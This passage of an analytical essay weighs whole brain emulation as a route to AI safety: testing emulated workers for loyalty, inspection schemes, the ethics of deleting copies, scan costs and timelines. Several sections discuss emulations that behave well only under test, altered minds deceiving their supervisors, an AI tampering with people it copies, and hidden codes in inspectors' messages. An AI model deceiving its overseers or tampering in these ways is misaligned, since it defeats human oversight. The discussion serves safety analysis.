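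Secrecy also revealed the atomic bomb project. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to warn Stalin. An emulation group that suddenly stopped publishing would alert its rivals in the same way.

Knowing the design did not let the Soviet Union build a bomb at once. A history on the site Weapons and Warfare reports that problems with the plutonium reactor delayed the first test by eighteen months. If so, the delay lasted about as long as the time Soviet spies had saved the project. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* notes that the Soviet Union did not test a second bomb until more than two years after the first.

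The 4,000-year figure for the leader's thinking time requires plentiful computing power, which would also help a rival that stole an emulation. The rival could rent or buy the computers to run it, so it would not face an obstacle like building a reactor, which protected the American lead longest.

American experts also misjudged how much time they had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that expected a Soviet bomb around 1951. In 1948, Arthur Compton, who had directed a major bomb-project laboratory, said the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. The Soviet Union ended the American lead by testing a bomb in 1949. The American government found out weeks later, when a weather plane picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman was slow to accept the news.

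A group planning 4,000 years of work would have to decide when to stop preparing and start using the results. If it expected a four-year lead but had only two years, half of its programme would be unfinished when a rival appeared. The 1946 assessment also overestimated a lead by two years, though within a wider margin.

The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly for safety. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would not agree. That same year, scientists at Los Alamos held a conference on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and Fuchs attended, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

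The comparison is partly unfair to Salamon. More time would not have helped American diplomats much, because they needed the Soviet Union to agree, while a group working on a technical problem could make progress alone. But that group would also need others to agree once it wanted everyone else to adopt its solution.

### Choosing and testing the workers

The group would have to trust its emulated workers for what the workers would experience as a very long time. Salamon imagined testing a person repeatedly, restarting from the beginning each time, and then placing copies in narrow roles within a larger structure. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and called it a dystopian picture of how to make a group more predictable than its members.

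Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains how such a system might work. He expects the best candidates for scanning to combine ability with suitable values and an unusual view of their own survival. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, hold that what matters in survival is that memories and character continue, whatever carries them. On that view, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening after drinking too much. Others might care about their own survival in the usual way and still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

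Such people may not be rare. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the question covered only one successor, and an emulated worker would also have to accept ending while other copies carried on.

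Once a group had scanned someone, it could put copies of the emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor the software directly for signs of disloyalty. Because each copy would start from the same saved state, a good result for one would be evidence about the others. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep the version that did best.

Testing on this scale could find fairly rare failures, but even rarer ones would have many chances to occur in a long programme. Suppose 100 researchers each work for 4,000 years of their own time, and the group replaces each one with a fresh copy every year, making 400,000 one-year stints. If 1,000 independent tests produced no betrayal, the group could be 95% confident only that the betrayal rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 1,200 betrayals. The group would need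 about 1.2 million tests without a betrayal to be equally confident that the expected number was below one.

At a day each, those tests would take about 3,300 years of emulated time, less than 1% of the programme's 400,000 researcher-years, so the group could probably run them all. Making them realistic would be harder, because a worker who knew about the testing could behave well in any situation that looked like a test. Knowing about the testing might also make workers behave well outside the tests, since they could never be sure that a chance to steal the files was real.

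### Replacing workers without losing what they learn

Hanson objects that a team loses what its workers learned if it keeps restarting them from one saved state. This problem is especially serious for a research programme that would last thousands of years, because each new copy would have to read its predecessors' notes. If that took three months of every one-year stint, 4,000 years would leave only 3,000 for research, and the notes would keep growing.

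Shulman allows the group to save new states after a worker has learned something useful, and to make later copies from those. This would preserve the learning but bring back some of the drift. Each saved state might differ so little from the previous one that it passed every test, even though the latest differed greatly from the template. The group would have to compare each new state with the original person as well as with the previous state. Someone would also have to decide which changes were corruption and which were honest changes of mind, since a careful researcher should change their mind about something over centuries of study.

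In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that testing could make minds much more loyal, because evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams. A more loyal mind would probably lose something else, perhaps mental agility. He also thinks a large mind's values may not be separate from the rest of it, in which case a group could not hold the values fixed while everything else adapted to new work.

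Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would agree more easily, and notes that organisations share values much better on a small scale than on a large one. This helps a plan that relies on a hundred researchers in one building more than a plan that relies on a civilisation of copies.

### Inspectors and secret police

A leader might not need to rely on secrecy alone. Shulman says two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copied emulations from both sides. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, which would protect them from tampering, and all would see the same information from its sensors. Any one of them could warn the outside world of a violation.

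A state would normally worry that inspectors might reveal its secrets. Shulman's design reduces this risk by using emulated inspectors, which can be made to forget what they saw, unlike humans. They are regularly reset to an earlier saved version and can report only in short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes. A safety-minded leader could use the same arrangement to show rivals that it was working on safeguards and not on weapons, without revealing its methods.

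The arrangement is hard to start, because the rival needs trustworthy emulations of its own before it can send inspectors, and it has none during the lead. It would have to let the leader scan one of the rival's citizens and run the emulation on the leader's computers, then find some way to check that nobody had altered the copy.

The same methods could also keep a tyrant in power. Shulman warns that a government could copy a saved state billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police, and replace each copy before its loyalty weakened. There could be one such copy for every other resident. He points out that this force could defend a liberal constitution or impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictatorships often fall when officials lose faith or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that could restart its staff every week would face little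 risk of either.

Hanson's objections are much less reassuring about guards than about researchers. Fresh copies make poor scientists because they forget what they learned, but a guard has little to learn. A state that needed only obedience could accept the loss of innovation, at least if it had no competitors. Shulman's method may therefore suit a police force better than the laboratory Salamon had in mind.

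Shulman also worries that the threat of retaliation, which has discouraged nuclear war between people, might not deter a superorganism. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to strike. A superorganism could treat the loss like the deletions it makes every day and restore its members once it had new hardware.

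### Making emulations smarter

Emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would still be only as clever as the people scanned, and the group would be tempted to improve them. Shulman suggests altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Salamon warned that the emulated brains could quickly become inhuman once people started editing them.

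Choosing which changes to keep by test scores is dangerous because the group can measure whether an altered worker solves harder problems, but has no comparable measure of whether the worker still cares about the same things. If it keeps whatever raises the scores, it will also keep any unnoticed changes in values that result. If each accepted alteration independently has a 1% chance of causing such a change, the chance of at least one after 100 alterations is about 63%.

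The group could stop after modest gains, or let each improved generation study the next alteration for a long time before trying it. It could also keep unaltered copies of the template to supervise the altered ones. This might work for a while, because the only good way to find out whether a changed mind is cleverer is to let it spend time on hard problems, and its supervisors could run at the same speed. Later generations might be able to deceive their supervisors.

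The people who volunteered for this plan might be poorly suited to it. Early scans would destroy the brain, so volunteers would tend to be unusually willing to take risks. Those who then let the group alter them would also have to accept that many of their copies would be damaged. Neither trait suggests caution, so the group would have to look for that separately.

Competition would make restraint harder. Shulman warns that if a change made workers more productive but raised their risk of insanity or altered values, an unregulated market might drive out the lines of emulations that refused it. He thinks the population could eventually become one that both earlier humans and earlier emulations would regard as worthless.

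A leader without competitors could refuse such changes, which is a good argument for having a lead, but it could not refuse them indefinitely once rivals arrived. Shulman proposes that emulations create a single authority strong enough to stop the race, with early members chosen and tested for benevolence. This would require the same methods that he fears a tyranny could use.

### Whether the group would be wronging its workers

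Shulman's reply about the forgotten evening applies to a copy that lives for a few hours, but it is less convincing for a researcher who has worked for a year, made friends among the other emulations and formed new plans. On the earlier figures, 400,000 such lives would end during the programme, not counting the copies made for testing. Salamon acknowledged in her talk that moral objections might prevent this kind of control.

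In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate those objections with an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers and spends about ten million subjective years making her safe. It makes her believe she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain until she chooses correctly. It also restores her to her most productive moods and deletes thousands of copies of her. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction. They do not say that every emulation would suffer all ten, or that an ethical method is impossible, but they think developers should wait until they have one.

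Much of what happens to Emma would also happen to the copies in Shulman's plan. For example, staged situations are a form of deception, and a group that kept its copies away from the outside world would be confining them.

The company could claim self-defence, since an unsafe emulation might threaten humanity. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone. They compare destroying the rest to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills might one day cause a disaster. The company also created the danger itself. The company could try to make up for the harm by giving Emma pleasure, but Bradley and Saad reply that pleasure for one copy does nothing for another that has already been deleted.

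A safety-minded group could defend itself better than the company can, because it could get consent. Emma was made from a mix of other people's brains and never had a chance to refuse. A template could study the whole plan for years and agree to it before the scan, without anyone altering their brain to get that answer. Every copy would remember that decision. Bradley and Saad object to consent that developers obtain through deception and brainwashing, but this consent would involve neither.

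A copy that agreed to be deleted after a stint of work might change its mind partway through. If the group deletes it anyway, it uses the earlier agreement to kill someone who is asking to live, but if it releases the copy, someone leaves with the project's secrets. The group could instead pause dissenting copies and promise to restart them after the emergency, or let them retire at a very low speed on an isolated machine. Pausing seems practical because storage is much cheaper than computing, though it would still be confinement without a known end. A group unwilling to promise even this should probably not make the copies.

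The company's remaining defence is that if it slowed down to treat Emma well, a less ethical rival would win. A safety-minded group would be in the same position, since better treatment would use up part of its lead. The defence has some force if the rival really is less ethical and close behind. But every competitor can say this about the others, and a group with a four-year lead can least honestly claim to have no time.

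### If the leader is not careful

A careless or power-hungry group would gain as much thinking time as a careful one, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the researchers are working on. Salamon acknowledged this danger, noting that copies of a single person might take over through business or hacking and then use their power to invent AI that made things even less stable.

She replies that a secure lead removes one reason for carelessness, since a leader who is thousands of subjective years ahead doesn't need to skip safety work to save time. Emulated people might also take a longer view, because they could expect very long lives and would already have seen technology transform the world. But a leader may still cut corners out of overconfidence or greed, and a group that expected to live for centuries might become more determined to hold on to power.

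Salamon's better answer is that people can prepare before emulation exists. They understand human candidates far better than they understand the AI systems that might come later, so governments or outside experts could agree years ahead on selection rules, rights for copies and methods of inspection. This would help only if the eventual leader had to follow those rules. A secret project could ignore them, and by the time anyone noticed, its emulated workers might have had centuries of subjective time to plan how to respond.

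Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation arrive early enough for the plan to work. Extra funding would make little difference to hardware and might help neuroscience most, but any progress would also speed up brain-like AI. She raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could come first and develop emulation, and that the emulated researchers could then design a more advanced and safer AI. The group would have to make sure that the first AI had not tampered with the people it was copying.

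## A 2026 estimate of emulation's chances of arriving before superintelligence

Salamon's plan works only if emulation arrives before much more powerful AI. djbinder's memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the source of many of the earlier chip and microscope figures, concludes that emulation almost certainly won't unless governments halt AI development. The memo also works out what scanning a human brain would involve, which affects who could do it and who would notice.

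### What a scan has to record

djbinder separates scanning from neural modelling partly because they cost money in different ways. People differ mainly in their wiring, so the field would pay for most of the modelling once, but somebody has to pay for a new scan of every person.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. djbinder allows 100 bits for each one, enough to record which cells it joins and its type, strength and position. That comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2,000 terabytes. Another 1,000 bits for each neuron adds less than 1%. To extract this information, a laboratory would have to collect about 10²¹ bytes of images, roughly 500,000 times as much data.

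A hundred bits may be too few. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for emulation, argues that a scan must also measure the density of many proteins in each neuron's membrane, probably dozens of kinds, because they change how the cell processes signals. Laboratories can mark these proteins with fluorescent antibodies, but only four to six kinds per imaging pass. Recording 20 kinds would take four or five passes, and on djbinder's assumption that costs rise with each pass, a $4 billion scan would cost $16–20 billion. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that scanning could be cheaper because the brain may have only a few hundred types of cell, and a neuron's shape may reveal its type.

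### Sixteen thousand microscopes

The scan that djbinder describes uses expansion microscopy. Technicians soak brain tissue in a gel that swells it to 16–24 times its original width, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. The best current system images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, one microscope would need 900,000 years to image a human brain.

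A newer type of microscope collects data 56 times faster, which would reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years. Its resolution is still too low to trace dense wiring, and nobody has combined its speed with the other system's resolution. At today's prices of up to $250,000 each, 16,000 of these microscopes would cost about $4 billion. djbinder estimates that the parts would cost $50,000–100,000 per microscope if bought in bulk.

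AI could design the procedure, and robots could move the samples, but someone or something still has to fix the brain chemically, cut it into about 1.2 million blocks, and swell, stain and image each block. The gel takes about 12 hours to set, and technicians have to apply it twice. Chemistry alone therefore takes several weeks. After that, the only way to finish sooner is to process more blocks at once:

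| Microscopes | Imaging time | Cost of parts in bulk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 10 years | $80–160 million |
| 4,000 | 4 years | $200–400 million |
| 16,000 | 1 year | $0.8–1.6 billion |
| 64,000 | 3 months | $3.2–6.4 billion |
| 192,000 | 1 month | $10–19 billion |

The first two rows extend djbinder's arithmetic to slower scans. The handling takes 1.8–3 million hours of work at any scan speed, and djbinder expects robots to cost about as much as the people they replace.

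These figures leave out proofreading. Experts who checked a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Even with the eightyfold saving that Schons credits to PATHFINDER, the work would occupy almost two million people for a year. The $4 billion scan is therefore possible only once software can trace neurons with almost no human help. djbinder expects advanced AI to do this, and estimates that the computing for the tracing would then cost $0.5–5 million.

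A reader called the memo correct and important but criticised djbinder for not explaining at the top how AI had helped to write it. djbinder then added a note saying that the ideas were djbinder's own and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written most of the appendices. The appendices contain mistakes. One entry gives the width of a one-millimetre block after sixteenfold swelling as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. At the correct size, the gel that the memo spreads over 10 to 20 rooms would fit in a few buckets. Another entry allows 6.5 hours to image each block, although 16,000 microscopes sharing 1.2 million blocks would have nearly five days for each. Neither mistake changes the number of microscopes, which would take up most of the space.

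### What outsiders could watch

Few organisations could build a plant like this, and it would be hard to build secretly. Its 16,000 microscopes would far exceed manufacturers' current annual output, so making them would require new factories and huge numbers of cameras, lasers and precision stages. Mouse research would not be a plausible cover story, because the plant could scan a mouse brain every three or four hours.

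A group could hide a slower scan more easily. It might buy 1,600 microscopes through several companies and run them for ten years, but a rival with 16,000 could start nine years later and finish at the same time. A group that wanted to move fast would have to accept being noticed. Governments that noticed could demand inspections before the scan was finished, while they still had time to agree on who could use it.

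Whoever owns the microscopes controls who gets scanned, but not who runs the resulting file. Even after hundredfold compression, the raw images would take about 250 years to send at ten gigabits a second. Once software had traced the neurons, the remaining 2,000 terabytes would take about 20 days to send and fit on about 70 large hard drives. Inspectors would therefore need to guard the storage as well as the microscopes, especially after tracing.

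Some researchers expect scanning to become much cheaper. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome proposed that a project could scan a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. Logan Collins of Washington University suggested using a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. One beam might image a whole brain in about a year.

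Collins's estimate assumes tissue expanded to four times its width and image points 300 nanometres across, which is 75 nanometres in the original tissue. djbinder thinks a scan needs points of about 15 nanometres. These are five times finer in each direction, so the scan would need 125 times as many points and, at the same speed, would take 125 years instead of one. Collins acknowledged that tracing neurons might require finer images and more time.

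If the price of a human scan did fall to $100 million, many universities and companies could afford one, and governments could no longer control emulation by watching a few large plants. They would have to watch the computers instead, because running an emulation would still take a great many chips. Cheap scanning would also produce many templates with different owners, which Eckersley and Sandberg thought might be safer.

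### Whether emulation could arrive first

In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford for the Foresight Institute's workshop, which Sandberg co-chaired. They asked whether a concerted effort could make emulation arrive before general AI, so that software minds with human values could help make AI safe. The plan required that general AI not be extremely close, that extra effort greatly speed up emulation, and that the effort not create other serious risks.

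The outlook for the first condition has worsened. One speaker, David Dalrymple, based a plan on general AI arriving in ten years, around 2033. Another, Lisa Thiergart, had cut an estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five, around 2028. djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but expects human emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s.

AI has also advanced quickly since djbinder wrote the memo. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, partly because progress had been so fast since about the summer (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Brain research has not sped up comparably.

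The second condition also looks doubtful. McIntyre discussed uploading a human within five years, or by 2028, yet nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The workshop's three winning projects received $6,000 in total. djbinder estimates that the world spends tens of millions of dollars a year on emulation, so $1 billion would be a huge increase. But such a small field could not spend it quickly, because hiring and training specialists takes years. djbinder expects almost no benefit from new funding if general AI is less than five years away.

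The third condition is still disputed. The workshop report warned that learning how human thought works might speed up AI, while djbinder estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day.

Carboncopies gives a different reason to fund emulation now, which is to hedge against AI stalling. If AI companies can no longer make progress by building larger systems, they may need new ideas, perhaps from the human brain. AI has not stalled so far, though, and this argument does little to reassure people worried about safety, because the same ideas could make brain-like AI possible.

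*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* says that a perfectly secret project with unlimited time could achieve emulation before superintelligence. It also says that a sudden breakthrough allowing researchers to map every human synapse before they understood the brain would be at least a start. Researchers would still have to do the neural modelling after such a breakthrough.

### Whether an early emulation would help

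Even if emulation came first, djbinder doubts it would help much. The chips would cost $40,000 an hour and run the emulation at one to five times human speed, so an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost $8,000–40,000. A living expert costs about $200 an hour. People who want a trusted adviser to check AI systems could hire 40 to 200 living experts for the price of one emulated expert.

The emulation might also differ from the person they trusted. Common drugs and small genetic differences can change how people learn and feel, so small errors in the rules for how synapses change could alter an emulation's personality. djbinder suggests that a failed copy might be effectively drunk or insane. A short test could miss this because the errors would build up as the emulation learned.

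This objection is strong against the first emulations but weaker against a mature technology. Developers could run a copy for a year, compare it with what friends and colleagues knew of the original, and correct the model. This would take time and a lot of money.

### What $100 million would buy

djbinder estimates the value of funding emulation before general AI exists. In the memo's most favourable scenario, governments agree to a moratorium once general AI exists, and AI then helps researchers build emulations in about 12 months. Earlier funding helps only if it makes emulations ready just before the moratorium would otherwise collapse.

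Let h be the chance that the moratorium collapses in any month, T the number of months needed to build emulations, and Δ the number of months that earlier funding saves. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is approximately

hΔ · e^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T, which means the moratorium lasts on average as long as the work takes. The chance is then Δ/(eT). djbinder expects $100 million to save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the earlier research. With T at 12 months, the highest possible chance is 0.9%. Real moratoriums are unlikely to last exactly the right time, so djbinder uses 0.3%.

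The rest of the estimate depends on two conditions. djbinder gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit nobody could get more cheaply, and, if so, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a moratorium. If both hold, djbinder supposes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points:

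0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

The investment would therefore prevent such a catastrophe in about three cases out of a million. djbinder expresses this as a risk reduction of 0.3 basis points, or 0.003 percentage points, per billion dollars. djbinder estimates that smaller investments reduce risk more per dollar, with 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million investment and 0.05 for a $1 billion one, and thinks only the smallest might be worth making.

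Both 10% figures are guesses, and a funder who put the chance of a moratorium at 50% would get an answer five times larger. The 12 months is a less obvious assumption. If governments stopped AI before it could do most of the neural modelling, emulation might take another 20 years. If $100 million, more than the field now spends in a year, shortened that by a year, the chance that the money made a difference would be at most 1/(e × 20), or 1.8%, twice djbinder's figure. The chance would be that high only if the moratorium lasted about 20 years on average, and governments would probably fund emulation themselves long before it ended.

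### If AI develops emulation

General AI will probably come first, so it may also make emulation possible. djbinder estimates that with very capable AI, neural modelling would take 3–12 months, tests on mice 2–4 months and a human scan another 2–4 months. The steps mostly have to happen in order because each depends on the previous one's results. djbinder calls six months very optimistic and thinks the work could easily take more than a year.

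AI would speed up the thinking far more than the laboratory work. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a human scan lasting two to four months would need 48,000–96,000 microscopes. djbinder doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. Bone and tissue limit what any instrument can detect from outside the head, but a detailed scan has to record structures 15 nanometres across throughout the brain.

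The company or government with the best AI would probably lead in emulation too, and brain researchers would depend on that AI. A safety-minded group without its own AI would have to rent somebody else's, and the owner could read its questions or cut it off. A rival with equally good AI could work out the neural modelling, so the leader's main advantage would be its microscopes. That might give it a lead of a year or so, while the rival built its own plant and finished a scan.

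That lead might not matter much. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so the leader's power would come mostly from its AI. Emulated people might still be useful as supervisors whom others trusted, but by then the AI would have been running without their supervision for a year or more.

The group would also have to check that the AI had not altered the people it helped to copy, a danger Salamon raised. It could give the same scan to two AI systems from competing developers and compare the emulations they produced. This would catch tampering by one system, but not a mistake that both had made.

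### What an AI slowdown would change

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No company could risk slowing down alone. The letter says the world still lacks the technical and political tools for a joint slowdown (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

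The main proposal since then would not delay AI long enough for emulation to arrive first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests laws that would require outside testing and stop AI from improving itself without limit, but calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei had written in the September essay that after a slowdown "progress will still seem fast". Emulation is perhaps 20 years away without advanced AI, so even if AI were delayed by a few years, emulation would still be well behind.

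A slowdown could help more if it began after AI was good enough to trace neurons and work out how synapses change, but before anyone built superintelligence. Emulation might then need only a year or two. The timing would be hard, because AI able to do that much brain research could probably also help design better AI. Governments would have to let AI do brain research while stopping it from doing AI research.

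If governments enforced a slowdown by tracking large groups of AI chips, they would also find anyone running an unsafe copy of an emulation, so a rival that stole the leading emulation group's files could not run them secretly. But the leader would need permission to use its own chips and would have to explain why emulations should be exempt from rules meant for AI.

Other countries might not believe the explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow a race that his company is winning, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. People would have the same reason to distrust an emulation group that asked its rivals to wait. The group could respond by letting outsiders run the inspections and decide whom to scan, but it would lose some of the control that its lead was supposed to provide.
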